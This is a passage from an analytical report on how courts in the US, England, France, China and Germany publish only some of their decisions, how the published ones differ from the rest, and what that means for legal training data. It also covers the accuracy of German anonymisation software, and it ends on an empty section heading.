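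McAlister measured the gap by comparing the number of appeals that each court reported deciding on the merits with the number of results in each database for the same court and the same twelve months. She included decisions without reasons, because the providers say their databases include these, and counted each group of joined appeals as one. For the year to September 2017, the twelve regional appeals courts reported 34,045 merits decisions. Westlaw returned 24,446 results, Bloomberg Law 24,716 and Lexis 24,826, so each was missing 27% or 28% of the decisions. The government's free database of court opinions returned 17,297, about half. Coverage had been patchy for at least a decade, and in some years as many as 40% of decisions were missing.

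The courts differed far more than the databases did:

| Appeals court (seat) | Merits decisions reported | Results in Lexis | Results as a share of decisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First Circuit (Boston) | 904 | 493 | 55% |
| Sixth Circuit (Cincinnati) | 3,616 | 1,957 | 54% |
| Ninth Circuit (San Francisco) | 7,456 | 5,093 | 68% |
| Fourth Circuit (Richmond) | 3,397 | 3,260 | 96% |
| D.C. Circuit (Washington) | 481 | 917 | 191% |
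| All twelve | 34,045 | 24,826 | 73% |

Lexis was missing at least a quarter of the merits decisions from eight of the twelve courts. McAlister blames the courts' habits rather than the companies, because the totals vary widely between courts but little between the three companies.

The D.C. Circuit's figure is 191% because that court also posts procedural rulings, which appear in the search results but not in the count of merits decisions. The same problem inflates figures elsewhere, though by less. When McAlister checked the First Circuit's results one by one, she found that about 11% were procedural orders and some 20 were duplicates. Without them, the database had fewer than half of that court's merits decisions. Her percentages are therefore upper limits on coverage, as she says.

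The rate would be even lower if it covered all appeals. McAlister leaves out those that end on procedural grounds, often because the person appealing gave up or missed a step. These make up about a third of federal appeals, and the databases had roughly one in nine of them in the First Circuit.

Rantanen replied to McAlister in *Missing Decisions and the United States Court of Appeals* with data on the Federal Circuit, which hears nearly all American patent appeals and is the one federal appeals court that her statistics don't cover in a usable form. He matched each appeal's docket number with the documents on the court's website instead of comparing two totals, so he could see which appeals had no documents there and how each of those had ended.

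Of the Federal Circuit appeals filed in 2015, 31% had no final document on the website. That is close to McAlister's gap, but the explanation is different. In 23% of all appeals, the party that had appealed withdrew or let the case lapse. Most of the remaining 8% ended for reasons such as a missed deadline or a lack of jurisdiction, and only 16 of about 1,700 appeals ended in an order on the merits that was missing from the website. The Federal Circuit shows that a court can publish practically all its merits decisions. But an overall rate can hide gaps, and here the rulings on whether the court could hear an appeal were almost all missing. A model could learn a great deal about patents from the website but very little about how people lose the right to appeal.

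In Rantanen's data, about a fifth of the appeals filed in 2015 ended in a summary affirmance, a public document that upholds the decision below without giving reasons. These appeals raise the publication rate but add no legal reasoning to the published record. The court also changed what it posted. Between 2008 and 2014 it put many ordinary orders online, some as trivial as an extension of time, and then it nearly stopped. The share of appeals with no document of any kind on the website is 10% for those filed in 2011 and 35% for those filed in 2016. Readers could not tell from the published texts that the posting practice had changed and the cases had not.

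Both studies cover appeals courts and stop at about 2018, so the share missing today could be higher or lower. The published record is thinner for trial courts. The studies already described found written opinions for only a few percent of trial judges' actions, and those opinions are concentrated in a small part of the country. In 2004, three of the 94 federal trial districts closed 9.2% of the cases and produced 33.4% of the opinions, or about five times as many opinions per closed case as the other districts. What a model learns about federal trial judges therefore comes disproportionately from a few busy districts.

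State courts hear most American lawsuits, including nearly all evictions, divorces and disputes over unpaid builders' bills. Each state runs its own court system, and public access to trial judges' rulings varies by state. Calculating a national publication rate would require comparable counts from all fifty systems.

### England and Wales

English courts have discretion over which judgments they publish. The number that researchers cite comes from the Administrative Court, the part of the High Court that reviews decisions of the government and other public bodies. *LLM vs. Lawyers* (Izzidien, Sargeant and Steffek, 2024) cites earlier work by Somers-Joce and colleagues, which found that only 55% of 5,408 judgments from 2015 to 2020 were on the website of the British and Irish Legal Information Institute (BAILII). BAILII, a charity, was then the main free source of English judgments.

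The 5,408 judgments are only those that a subscription service had found, so they leave out any that a judge gave aloud and nobody transcribed. If there were many of these, the share of all the court's rulings on the main free website was well below 55%. The Administrative Court is also a senior court whose cases concern the powers of the state, so the share may well be lower for ordinary civil disputes.

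Since April 2022 the courts have sent judgments to the National Archives, which publishes them on Find Case Law, England's first official free collection. Bitkom doesn't mention this service. It presents BAILII as the British model and stresses that BAILII grew from private initiative without a state duty. The Incorporated Council of Law Reporting found one in five judgments missing from Find Case Law in its first full year. This may not be an improvement on BAILII's 45%, because the two checks covered different courts and used different lists. A database that began in 2022 also does little to recover the judgments from 2015 to 2020 that nobody released at the time.

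The new service did not change who decides which judgments are published, and it still doesn't routinely receive county court judgments. The Cambridge Law Corpus, the research collection Izzidien and colleagues used, has 356,011 decisions from courts and tribunals across the United Kingdom, dating from 1595 to June 2023. At the 2025 rate, the county courts of England and Wales would hold that many trials in under seven years.

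### France

France has the strongest rule of the five countries. The Digital Republic Act of October 2016 requires court decisions to be publicly available online for free, subject to special rules on confidentiality. Bitkom presents France as the example for Germany to follow, describing complete publication of the ordinary courts' decisions since 2016 and interfaces that let software download them.

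France passed a law in 2016 requiring court decisions to be published, but the government did not issue the decree that put it into practice until 2020. A ministerial order of 2021 then gave each type of court its own starting date. The two highest courts, the Cour de cassation for civil and criminal cases and the Conseil d'État for administrative ones, began in autumn 2021. In 2022 the appeals courts began publishing their civil, employment and commercial decisions, and the lower administrative courts also started. Nine first-instance civil courts, including those in Paris, Lyon and Marseille, followed in December 2023, and commercial courts a year later. Criminal decisions were among the last in the timetable, and the ministry has postponed several of the dates.

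A single French publication rate would therefore mean little, because the rate would be close to 100% for recent rulings of the Cour de cassation and zero for cases from the same month in courts whose start date for publication had not arrived. Bitkom compares the French rule with German practice, which makes the gap between the countries look larger than it is for first-instance judgments.

In the French system, the judge who wrote a judgment does not decide whether it is published. Once a court's start date for publication has passed, its decisions are supposed to go online regardless of how interesting they are or who won. Wins and losses in the same court should then be published at nearly equal rates, which removes most of the skew in outcomes among the cases that court decides. Coverage still differs between court levels and periods. A collection of French decisions downloaded in 2021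 consists mostly of rulings from the highest courts, while one from 2024 includes many appeal decisions and rulings from a few first-instance courts. A model trained on the 2021 collection would learn from a much narrower range of French cases, although the law on publication was the same in both years.

### China

China Judgments Online, the website of the Supreme People's Court, had more than 166 million judgments by July 2026. No other country in this comparison has a collection on that scale. The court's rules, which took effect in 2014 and were revised in 2016, require courts at every level to post their judgments once they are final. The exceptions are state secrets, crimes by minors, divorces, most cases that end in mediation, and anything else a court considers unsuitable for the internet. This last exception gives each court considerable discretion.

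For 2013 to 2018, researchers used gaps in the courts' running case numbers to estimate that 68% of criminal cases, 57% of administrative cases and 40% of civil cases were online. These are shares of all cases, presumably including some that the rules exempt from publication. The exemptions cover divorces and mediated disputes, which are civil cases, so some of the missing civil cases were left out intentionally.

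These shares are at least ten times the German ones, but they still leave a lot of room for error. If claimants won 75% of the civil cases that were online, and 40% of all civil cases were online, the published wins would make up 30% of the total. The outcomes of the other 60% would be unknown, so the true win rate could be anywhere between 30% and 90%. Realistic assumptions would narrow this range, but the size of the database would not.

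A Chinese judgment can also disappear after publication. More than 600,000 criminal judgments vanished from the official website in 2020 and 2021. Liebman, Stern, Wu and Roberts (2023) studied the deletions in *Rolling Back Transparency in China's Courts*, using their own copy of some 42 million cases published online between 2014 and 2018. They concluded that the removals reflected several overlapping, often ad hoc concerns rather than a single policy: the courts' image at home and abroad, their relations with other parts of the party and the state, the exposure of embarrassing social problems, and the risk that readers would copy the crimes.

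If they are right, the removals are harder to correct for than German selection. German judges leave out routine cases, so a researcher can at least guess which way that skews the collection. Removals with several motives can skew it in several directions, and the motives can change from year to year. The effect on a language model also depends on when somebody copied the site. A dataset from 2018 still has the deleted judgments and one from 2022 does not, so two models trained on "China Judgments Online" may have learned from different criminal judgments.

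After 2021 the courts also posted far fewer new judgments. The running total doesn't show this drop because it keeps rising even when fewer judgments are added each year. Postings have partly recovered since 2024, but a model will have much less text on recent Chinese practice than on practice in the late 2010s, and there is little reason to think that the courts cut every kind of case equally.

In late 2023, a notice from the Supreme People's Court about a new national judgments database began to circulate, and many Chinese lawyers and academics feared that the database would replace the public website. The new database collects judgments from courts across the country, but only court staff can use it, over the courts' internal network. The court also announced the People's Court Case Database, which opened to the public in February 2024 with a few thousand cases. Court officials select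 and edit these cases as examples for judges to consult.

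## How published decisions differ from the rest

A low publication rate misleads readers if published decisions differ from unpublished ones. To compare the two, researchers have taken information about unpublished decisions from dockets, paper files from court archives and the courts' own statistics.

Nearly all of this research is American, and studies differ in what they count as published. Some compare lawsuits with an opinion on Westlaw or Lexis to lawsuits without one. Others compare appeals decisions that bind later courts to decisions that don't. A language model can't learn from an opinion that nobody wrote, but its training data may well include non-binding decisions, which are shorter and less often quoted.

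### Settlements and money

For *Studying the Iceberg from Its Tip* (1990), Siegelman and Donohue listed the 4,310 job discrimination lawsuits filed in the federal trial court for Chicago and northern Illinois between July 1972 and December 1986, and searched Lexis for each docket number. They found opinions for 867 lawsuits (20%). They then read the original files, held in a federal records centre, for random samples of 114 lawsuits with an opinion and 105 without.

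Of the lawsuits without an opinion, 68% had settled, compared with 35% of those with one. A settled lawsuit can still have an opinion, because the judge may have ruled on something before the settlement. Weighting the samples by their shares of all the lawsuits gives a rough publication rate of 11% for those that settled and 34% for those that didn't.

Where claimants won money, the average amount per claimant was $47,907 in lawsuits with an opinion and $12,375 in the others. These averages come from only 15 and 18 lawsuits, so the exact ratio is unreliable. But lawsuits with an opinion also had files more than two and a half times as thick, and 13% of them were class actions, compared with 2% of the others.

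Siegelman and Donohue had expected much of this. If people fight over uncertain cases and settle clear ones, as Priest and Klein argued, opinions should contain a larger share of new and complicated claims. Claims under the age discrimination statute, then still a developing area of law, appeared in 25% of the lawsuits with an opinion and 6% of the rest. Managers, professionals, and technical and sales workers made up 58% of the claimants in lawsuits with an opinion and 43% in the others, while machine operators and fabricators made up 17% and 33%. Someone who knew job discrimination only from the opinions would think claimants were better paid than they usually were.

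In *Mapping the Iceberg*, Boyd, Kim and Schlanger (2020) made the same kind of comparison with 2,316 lawsuits brought by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces the law against job discrimination. About 10% of the lawsuits had an opinion on Westlaw or Lexis, and about 2% had one in a printed reporter.

According to the dockets, more than 80% of the EEOC lawsuits settled, but only 60 to 65% of those with opinions did. Relief averaged $574,708 in the lawsuits visible on Westlaw or Lexis and $221,868 across the whole set, so someone relying on those databases would overestimate the average by a factor of 2.6. The whole set includes the visible lawsuits, so the gap between visible and invisible lawsuits is even wider. If a tenth of the lawsuits in which the EEOC won relief were visible, relief in the rest averaged about $183,000.

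EEOC lawsuits are an unusual sample of discrimination cases. The agency chooses which employers to sue and has its own lawyers, so its settlement rate is a poor guide for an employee who sues alone. The contrast between lawsuits with and without opinions is more likely to carry over, because Siegelman and Donohue also found it in an earlier period and in cases not limited to one agency. In both studies, settled lawsuits were less than half as likely as others to produce an opinion. A model that learned about discrimination claims only from these opinions would overestimate the money an employee could expect and underestimate the chance of settling.

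### Rulings on motions

A dispositive motion asks the judge to end all or part of a case without a trial, for example because the claimant has no evidence on a necessary point. Siegelman and Donohue mention two studies by Franklin, from 1980 and 1981, which found that trial judges were more likely to publish a ruling that ended a case than one that let it continue. Kim and colleagues suspect that judges write more when the loser can appeal, and Franklin's finding fits that. The pattern would also make dispositive motions look more successful in published decisions than they are.

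Boyd, Kim and Schlanger did not find this distortion in the EEOC lawsuits. Dispositive motions succeeded at a fairly similar rate in the visible cases and in the full set, which is reassuring for anyone who learns law from opinions. A plausible explanation is that opinions come mostly from lawsuits that lasted longer and had more at stake, which affects settlement and relief because they describe how a whole lawsuit ended. A motion's success is the result of a single ruling. If judges have about as much reason to write when granting a motion as when denying it, both kinds of ruling enter the databases at similar rates, and by the odds formula the success rate stays about the same.

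The result may not hold beyond the EEOC. *Measuring Selection Bias in Publicly Available Judicial Opinions* (Reinert, 2019) studies motions to dismiss for failure to state a claim, where the judge assumes that the claimant's allegations are true and asks whether the law would then provide a remedy. Reinert found that Westlaw and Lexis over-represent certain kinds of decision, certain districts and certain kinds of case. The databases could therefore show the right dismissal rate for each kind of case and still give the wrong overall rate, because they hold too many cases of the kinds that judges usually dismiss. Reinert also worries that a skewed collection can change the law, since lawyers and judges rely on the databases when they argue and decide later motions.

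Published decisions also make it hard to measure change over time. After the Supreme Court confirmed in Ashcroft v. Iqbal (2009) that claimants must put more factual detail into their complaints, many people wanted to know whether judges had begun to dismiss more lawsuits. *Motions to Dismiss for Failure to State a Claim After Iqbal*, a study by the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency, compares 23 districts in 2006 and 2010 and includes the outcomes of orders missing from Westlaw and similar systems.

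The share of lawsuits with opinions in legal databases changes over time. In northern Illinois, Siegelman and Donohue found opinions on Lexis for 6% of the discrimination lawsuits from 1974 and 27% of those from 1986. Lexis officials told them that the company's policy had not changed, and the two researchers guessed that the share rose because the law had become more complicated.

### Where the opinions come from

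Siegelman and Donohue also took samples of between 135 and 182 discrimination lawsuits from each of seven federal districts and searched Lexis for opinions.

| Federal trial court | Discrimination lawsuits with an opinion on Lexis, 1973–87 |
| --- | --- |
| New York | 30.1% |
| Philadelphia | 24.4% |
| Chicago | 21.8% |
| San Francisco | 8.8% |
| Dallas | 5.7% |
| Atlanta | 5.5% |
| New Orleans | 5.5% |

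The three courts at the top also had the most civil cases, which surprised the researchers. Courts that published more of their discrimination cases generally published more of their other civil cases too. New York closed 22.4% of the seven courts' civil cases but supplied 38.5% of the opinions. The concentration of opinions in a few districts, which Kim and colleagues described for 2004, therefore goes back at least to the 1970s.

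This can skew the mix of legal rules as well as the statistics. Federal trial judges in New York follow the Second Circuit, the appeals court above them, and those in Dallas follow the Fifth Circuit. Where the two appeals courts disagree about a rule, a collection like this one has far more examples of the Second Circuit's version.

The appeals courts differ just as much in how often they make a decision binding. *Publication Policies and Practices* (2024), a chapter of Rachael Hinkle's book on selective publication, puts the Fourth Circuit's rate at 6%. Kagan and colleagues quote official rates for the year to September 2016 of under 4% in the Fourth Circuit and 38% in the D.C. Circuit. Yet McAlister found nearly all of the Fourth Circuit's merits decisions on Lexis. A dataset drawn from the court's website would include thousands of its decisions a year, compared with a hundred or two in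 a dataset drawn from the printed reporter.

### Whose appeals become precedent

The type of party makes a large difference to whether an appeal produces a binding decision. Brown and colleagues worked with official records of more than 400,000 federal appeals. The records contain coded facts about each case but no opinions, so the researchers also read a random sample of more than 1,400 non-binding decisions from six circuits. In the records for 2008 to 2018, they found these rates:

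| Kind of appeal | Share that ended in a binding opinion |
| --- | --- |
| Environmental cases | 59% |
| Civil cases that the US government had started | 37.9% |
| All civil appeals | 17.4% |
| Immigration appeals | 6.3% |
| Cases about prison conditions | 6.1% |
| Prisoners' habeas corpus cases (challenges to their detention) | 4.7% |
| Other civil rights cases by prisoners | 3.5% |
| Appeals by people without a lawyer | 2.1% |

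Appellants with a lawyer were more than twelve times as likely to get a binding opinion as those without one, which implies a rate of at least 25% for appellants with a lawyer. Commercial cases, which often involve companies, got binding opinions at more than double the average rate for civil appeals.

Part of the gap comes from the rule that a prisoner who has lost a habeas corpus case needs the court's permission to appeal. Courts issue very many refusals, which almost never become binding. When Brown and colleagues left these refusals out, the share of decisions that became binding rose from 4.7% to 12.3% in habeas cases and from 5% to 9.4% in all prisoners' civil appeals. For people without a lawyer, it rose only from 2.1% to 2.8%, so this procedure explains little of their disadvantage.

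The researchers do not claim that the lack of a lawyer causes the low rate. Under the Ninth Circuit's rules, as Kagan and colleagues describe them, a decision should be binding if it creates or changes a rule, draws attention to an overlooked one, or concerns a matter of substantial public importance. A company's lawyers know how to present an appeal in those terms, but a prisoner writing his own brief probably doesn't. Another criterion is that a lower court or agency has already published an opinion in the case, so a case that gets attention early is more likely to get it again on appeal.

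*The Future of Selective Publication* (2024), the closing chapter of Hinkle's book, concludes that adopting the same publication rules in all circuits would probably do little to reduce inequality.

Among non-binding decisions, people without a lawyer also tend to get shorter ones. For *Bottom-Rung Appeals* (2023), McAlister's team read and coded more than 11,000 merits decisions that the twelve regional appeals courts issued over six months. On average, people without a lawyer got decisions half as long as people with one, even when she compared cases that matched on outcome, on whether the decision was binding, and on whether there was oral argument. In one circuit, a person without a lawyer got a decision less than a tenth as long as the one a person with a lawyer got in a similar case in another circuit.

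McAlister also found more than 5,000 reasoned decisions that were missing from the commercial database she used. Of these, 85% involved people she describes as marginalised, including prisoners, criminal defendants and immigrants without a secure right to stay. The missing decisions are therefore far from random, which adds to her earlier findings on how many were missing.

People without a lawyer brought 48% of federal appeals in the year to September 2021. If the decisions in those appeals are half as long as the others, they supply only about a third of the words in a training corpus of all federal appellate decisions. The decisions missing from the databases reduce that share further, and training only on binding opinions would reduce it to almost nothing.

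### Judges' identity and politics

Appeals judges don't have to explain why they make one opinion binding and another not. Their criteria use words such as "importance" that leave much to personal judgment. Varsava, in *Opinion Authorship and Precedential Status* (2024), tested whether the gender and race of an opinion's author predict the choice. She used federal appeals decisions from 2005 to 2017 and focused on the half of the circuits where judges sign many opinions of both kinds.

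With other relevant factors held constant, opinions by men were more likely to be binding than opinions by women, and opinions by white judges more likely than opinions by Black judges. Opinions by graduates of the fourteen top-ranked law schools were also more likely to be binding, and the degree made a bigger difference for women than for men. Later judges cited opinions by women and Black judges less often, but this difference disappeared once Varsava accounted for which opinions were binding. The choice of which opinions to make binding may therefore explain the gap in citations. Since quotation is one way an opinion spreads through a training corpus, that choice could also affect whose reasoning appears most often in a model's training data.

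Varsava calls the study exploratory, and observational data can't show whether bias, the assignment of cases or something else produces the gaps. Earlier evidence on gender is mixed. Kagan and colleagues cite Merritt and Brudney's study of labour cases, which found no link between judges' gender and publication but found that panels with more graduates of elite law schools published more.

The influence of politics is harder to establish, because a researcher has to separate how judges vote from which votes they publish. *The Problem of Data Bias* (Carlson, Livermore and Rockmore, 2020) used computational text analysis on more than 150,000 opinions that the federal appeals courts published between 1970 and 2010, and found that the characteristics of the published cases varied with the party affiliations of the judges on the panel.

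Appeals courts generally don't choose a panel to suit the subject of a case, so panels of mostly Democratic appointees and panels of mostly Republican appointees should receive similar cases. If their published cases differ, the likely reason is that the panels make different choices about what to publish. Carlson and colleagues call their evidence of bias strong and warn that research on judges' politics that relies on published opinions can produce spurious results.

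Boyd, Kim and Schlanger found that the party of the president who appointed the judge seemed to affect the outcome in the EEOC lawsuits visible on the databases. The effect disappeared in the full set of lawsuits.

Selective publication can make judges who decide alike appear to decide differently. Suppose Democratic and Republican appointees each decide 1,000 lawsuits, and the agency wins 500 before each group. The Democratic appointees write opinions in 100 of the agency's wins and 100 of its losses, while the Republican appointees write opinions in 60 wins and 100 losses. In the written opinions, the agency wins 50% of the time before Democratic appointees and 37.5% before Republican appointees. A model trained only on those opinions could give an employer the false impression that the judge's party matters.

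Hinkle (2023), in *Publication and Strategy in the U.S. Courts of Appeals*, notes that higher courts very rarely review non-binding opinions, so a panel that disagrees with the court above it could protect a ruling by making it non-binding. Her 2024 book tested several versions of this idea, and Engel (2025) summarises the results in *The Blank Sheet*. Panels were more likely to make an opinion binding when they favoured its outcome. Political division within the panel and the panel's distance from the rest of the circuit or the Supreme Court also had the expected effects. All the effects were statistically significant but extremely small.

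Hinkle's result and the warning from Carlson and colleagues are compatible. Suppose a panel that prefers wins makes 13.5% of wins and 12.5% of losses binding. A true win rate of 30% would then appear as 31.6% among its binding decisions, a difference that hardly matters to someone estimating their chances. A panel with the opposite preference would produce an apparent rate of 28.4%. Someone studying the influence of party could mistake the gap of about three percentage points between the panels for a difference in how their judges vote.

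### The blank sheets of Germany's Constitutional Court

In the American studies, a fuller record than the published decisions usually exists, even if it is only a docket. Engel's own study concerns Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, where most rulings have no reasons available outside the court. The court has sixteen justices and received 4,640 new cases in 2024. Since it was founded, 96% of its cases have been constitutional complaints, in which a person, company or municipality argues that the state has violated its basic rights.

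Unlike the US Supreme Court, the German court must decide every case. To make this possible, the law allows a chamber of three justices to reject a complaint without giving reasons if they all agree. Lawyers call such a rejection a "blank sheet".

Engel collected the 8,888 rulings from 1998 to 2024 on the court's website and compared their number with the court's annual totals. The published share was below 10% every year and as low as about 3%. Justice Baer, a member of the court, told him that fewer than 1% of the rulings missing from the website have written reasons. The website therefore contains nearly all the reasoning that the court has released to anyone, including the parties. Former clerks told Engel that every complaint has a written advisory opinion, which all three justices read before deciding, but the court keeps these opinions confidential.

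The clerks also suggested why a chamber might prefer to give no written reasons. Three justices who agree that a complaint should fail may disagree about why, and without written reasons they need to agree only on the result. If so, the published rulings omit some of the questions on which the justices' reasoning diverged. In the United States, by contrast, the First Circuit's rule requires publication when a decision has a dissent or more than one opinion, unless all the judges agree not to publish.

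Engel had no texts of the unpublished rulings, so he could not compare the two groups directly. Instead, he checked whether certain justices took part in published rulings more often than their share of seats would predict. The nominating party made no consistent difference. Social Democratic nominees were overrepresented in published rulings in the early years of the data, and Christian Democratic nominees were overrepresented from the early 2000s. In one of the court's two senates, or divisions, female justices took part in published rulings more often than expected from 2011 to about 2021. In the other senate, gender made essentially no difference.

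The clearest differences were between individual justices. Each is responsible for certain subjects, and when family law passed from Justice Hohmann-Dennhardt to Justice Britz in 2011, the publication rate fell sharply. It rose again when Justice Radtke took over in 2018. Engel concludes that there is no clear bias and attributes much of the variation to personal style, though he stresses that his figures are associations and can't prove causes. The amount of constitutional text on family law available to a model therefore depends partly on which justice was responsible for the subject at the time.

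The success rate among published rulings rises and falls from year to year roughly in step with the rate among all complaints, but Engel plots the two on different scales, so their movements are similar but their levels are not. His conclusion therefore does not mean that published rulings give a fair picture of a complainant's chances.

The success rate must be higher among rulings with reasons than among all complaints, because the court may leave out its reasons only when it rejects a complaint. In an invented example, 1,000 people complain, five succeed, and the court gives reasons in 70 rulings, including those five. The success rate is then about 7% among the rulings with reasons, but 0.5% among all complaints.

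### Who wins, and which differences recur

Other courts do not tie publication to the result in this way, and the evidence on whether their published decisions favour one side is inconsistent. Among the lawsuits in Siegelman and Donohue's sample that ended in a win for either side, claimants won 13% of those with an opinion and 3% of those without one. But the 3% is one win in 30 lawsuits, and the difference was not statistically significant.

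Studies that Kagan and colleagues cite differ on whether a decision's outcome is linked to its publication. In asylum cases, appeals judges appear more likely to publish a decision that favours the applicant. In cases involving the National Labor Relations Board, which oversees relations between employers and unions, publication was unrelated to whether the employer or the union won. A survey of 800 cases on officials' immunity from lawsuits found some evidence that judges publish strategically when they reach certain constitutional results.

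Siegelman and Donohue predicted that appeals courts would reverse published trial rulings more often than unpublished ones, because published rulings include more unusual decisions. They cite a 1988 study by Songer that gives this prediction only weak support. Songer found only a slightly higher reversal rate for published rulings, and a surprisingly high rate for unpublished ones.

| Difference between published decisions and the rest | Where researchers found it | How consistent it is |
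| --- | --- | --- |
| Fewer settlements | Job discrimination lawsuits, in two studies | Same direction and similar size in both |
| Larger sums of money | The same two studies | Same direction, but the older study has few cases |
| Fewer prisoners, immigrants and people without lawyers | Federal appeals | Large gaps in binding status, length and availability |
| More decisions from a few courts | US trial and appeals courts | Found wherever researchers compared courts |
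| More wins for one side | Asylum cases, German constitutional complaints | Absent or uncertain in other fields |
| Influence of judges' politics | US appeals courts | Real but very small in the US, no steady pattern in Germany |

Some differences recur in almost every field of law because they arise from how courts ordinarily work. Settlements leave judges little to write about, large claims justify the cost of long litigation, people without lawyers seldom present an appeal as a new question of law, and each court has its own habits about what to post. These conditions skew the published record in the same direction across fields. But whether wins or losses generate more published text depends on the court and type of claim, so a correction that works for asylum appeals could make the figures for labour disputes less accurate.

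## What removing names and details does

German courts have to remove identifying details from a judgment before they release it. This takes time and carries legal risk, so courts leave many judgments unpublished and out of training corpora. The judgments they do release are missing some facts that the result may have depended on.

### How courts pseudonymise a judgment

Suppose a German court decides the bathroom dispute. Its judgment names the builder and the homeowner and gives the address of the house. It also records that the homeowner uses a wheelchair and that she texted the builder on 3 March, giving him until 10 March to fix the tiles. The judge finds that one week was long enough, because the homeowner could not use the bathroom safely.

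Court staff look first for direct identifiers, such as names, addresses, phone numbers, number plates and dates of birth, and then for indirect ones, which identify a person only in combination or to somebody with local knowledge. Doan Dang and Werner (2026), in *Wie robust ist die vollautomatische Anonymisierung von Gerichtsentscheidungen?*, include jobs, academic titles and health among the indirect identifiers, and give the example of the only red house in a small village. German courts treat a text as anonymous if identifying somebody would take so much time, money and technology that nobody is likely to do it.

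Staff then replace what they have found. A name can become an initial, a row of dots or an invented name. A reader can still follow who did what if "B." stands for the builder throughout, but this is harder when every name becomes dots. A second check follows, and a judge approves the release.

North Rhine-Westphalia is the only German state with binding rules for anonymizing judgments, according to Arbeitskreis Informationsfreiheit. Courts elsewhere mostly rely on general data protection law and their own guidance, so two courts may remove different details from similar judgments.

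### The cost of a text fit for release

In the same report, from May 2026, the working group estimates that the two checks take up to about three hours per judgment, depending on length. At three hours each, checking the 12,537 civil judgments that Berlin's regional court delivered in 2023 and 2024 would have kept about a dozen people busy full time for both years. Shorter judgments take less time, so the number of people needed would be lower.

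The working group thinks this workload is probably one reason publication rates for first-instance decisions are in the low single digits. Its evidence is a short questionnaire that information commissioners answered, partly by asking justice ministries, so the answers reflect what officials believe. Doan Dang and Werner, without hedging, attribute the low rates to the cost of manual anonymisation.

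A pseudonymisation tool has not brought North Rhine-Westphalia anywhere near full publication, probably because judges still choose what to release. All the state's courts have had the tool since March 2023, and they use it heavily. Doan Dang and Werner estimate that German courts deliver about 1.5 million judgments a year. If the state's share of those judgments matches its share of the population, the 8,000 to 9,000 decisions it adds to its database each year are about 3% of its judgments.

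Removing names and details also affects which judgments are selected, because it takes longer when a judgment is full of personal detail. Officials told the working group that such texts may no longer make sense afterwards, or that readers may still recognise the people in them. A dispute about a rare illness in a small town is therefore probably less likely to reach a corpus than one about a clause in a standard contract, even if the court finds both equally interesting.

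A court's failure to remove a name can also be expensive for databases that republish its decisions. In 2022 a Berlin court released a decision without removing a lawyer's name, so anyone could read that he was in financial trouble. openJur, a free database that runs on donations, had copied the text. When the lawyer complained almost a year later, openJur removed his name within 20 minutes, but he still sued for damages and an injunction. heise online's *Anonymization error* reports that the case threatened openJur's existence because the association cannot check hundreds of thousands of decisions for the courts' mistakes.

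In May 2025 the Hamburg Regional Court ruled for openJur, though the lawyer could still appeal. It held that a database may generally trust a text a court has published, and that European data protection law makes an exception for journalism. openJur's work counted as journalism partly because the association chooses which decisions to publish and highlight. Somebody who copied every available decision into a dataset could not use that reason, although the court thought the exception for science should also protect openJur.

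### The tools and their error rates

Several states now use software that marks the passages to be replaced. JANO, which Hesse and Baden-Württemberg developed together, has been in regular use in their civil courts since December 2025. It suggests replacements, and court staff approve them. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence in court*, JANO has achieved higher hit rates than manual work on routine tasks, but the article gives no figures.

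Far more is known about the software behind ALeKS, which Bavaria and Lower Saxony are developing to pseudonymise judgments and draft headnotes, the short summaries printed above them. The pseudonymisation part comes from LeAK, a research model from the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg. The university's team trained LeAK only on local courts' tenancy and traffic judgments, according to two of its members (Adrian and Heinrich, 2026, *Unser Prototyp und das Projekt des Bayerischen Justizministeriums ALeKs*). An improved version found 99% of the direct identifiers in judgments of that kind.

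The LeAK model did worse on 236 general civil judgments from Munich's higher regional court. It found 95.7% of the 5,544 high-risk passages, such as names and addresses, and missed 239. AnGer, a newer model also trained on higher-court judgments, found 99.7% and missed 17.

Adrian and Heinrich project these results onto the 50,000 decisions that Bavaria wants to publish. LeAK would miss about 50,600 high-risk passages and AnGer about 3,600, before any human review. The projection assumes that all 50,000 decisions resemble the Munich ones, so it is too pessimistic if many are local tenancy and traffic cases. Adrian and Heinrich also belong to the team that built both models, and they are arguing for the newer one. The drop is still plausible, since Niklaus, Mamié and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Anonymization of Swiss Federal Supreme Court Rulings*, also found that models did better after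 training on text from the same field.

If a judgment names the builder twenty times and the software masks nineteen, it has found 95% of the mentions, but readers can still identify the builder. *The Text Anonymization Benchmark (TAB)* (2022) therefore counts a person as protected only if the software masks every mention. AnGer still did well on the Munich judgments by that standard, since its 17 misses can affect at most 17 of the 236 texts.

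Software finds some kinds of detail much more easily than others. Doan Dang and Werner report these results for higher-court judgments:

| Kind of passage | Share the software found |
| --- | --- |
| Names of people | 99% |
| Addresses | 98% |
| Court file numbers | 93% |
| Names of firms | 92% |
| Dates | 84% |
| Intellectual property, such as song titles | 77% |
| Indirect identifiers | 53% |

The test counted a passage as found only if the software also put it in the right category, so some of the misses are passages it found but mislabeled. When the researchers checked 117 judgments in which the software had apparently missed exactly one direct identifier, only 19 of the misses were real. In most of the others, the software had split a passage in two, the human annotators had made a mistake, or the detail was less sensitive than its label suggested.

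Human staff make mistakes too. FAU Erlangen-Nürnberg's *Sachbericht zum Verwendungsnachweis*, the AnGer project's final report, concludes that the anonymisation software does at least as well as current manual practice on the kinds of judgment it was trained on. On other kinds, people have to make up for its weaker performance. Berlin, Hamburg and Rhineland-Palatinate remain sceptical, partly because they would have to check every text by hand anyway.

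### Which judgments Bavaria will release

Bavaria's state government plans to publish the 50,000 judgments within three years. Bitkom reports that central offices at the higher regional courts will check the software's work, but it doesn't explain how the judgments will be chosen. Adrian and Heinrich add only that the judgments will come from several levels of court and areas of law, and neither source mentions a random sample.

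Tenancy and traffic judgments from local courts are the easiest for LeAK to handle, so an office working towards a target of 50,000 has a reason to start with them. The collection would then contain far more everyday disputes than today's databases, which would be an improvement, but it could still misrepresent how common each kind of dispute is.

Some lawyers want decisions to be selected even when software reduces the work of removing names and details. In beck-aktuell's *Öffentlicher Zugang zu Gerichtsurteilen* (2026), the law professor Olaf Meyer argues that overworked judges often write pragmatic judgments meant only to settle one case. He shares the Berlin government's worry that important decisions would get lost among them. He does not oppose wide publication but wants a way to ensure that only valuable decisions go into AI systems.

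Meyer has a point about reasoning, since a model that learns legal argument from hurried judgments may argue badly. But a developer can give leading decisions more weight in training without discarding the others. If the others were filtered out before release, nobody could learn from their text how ordinary cases end.

### The facts that go with the names

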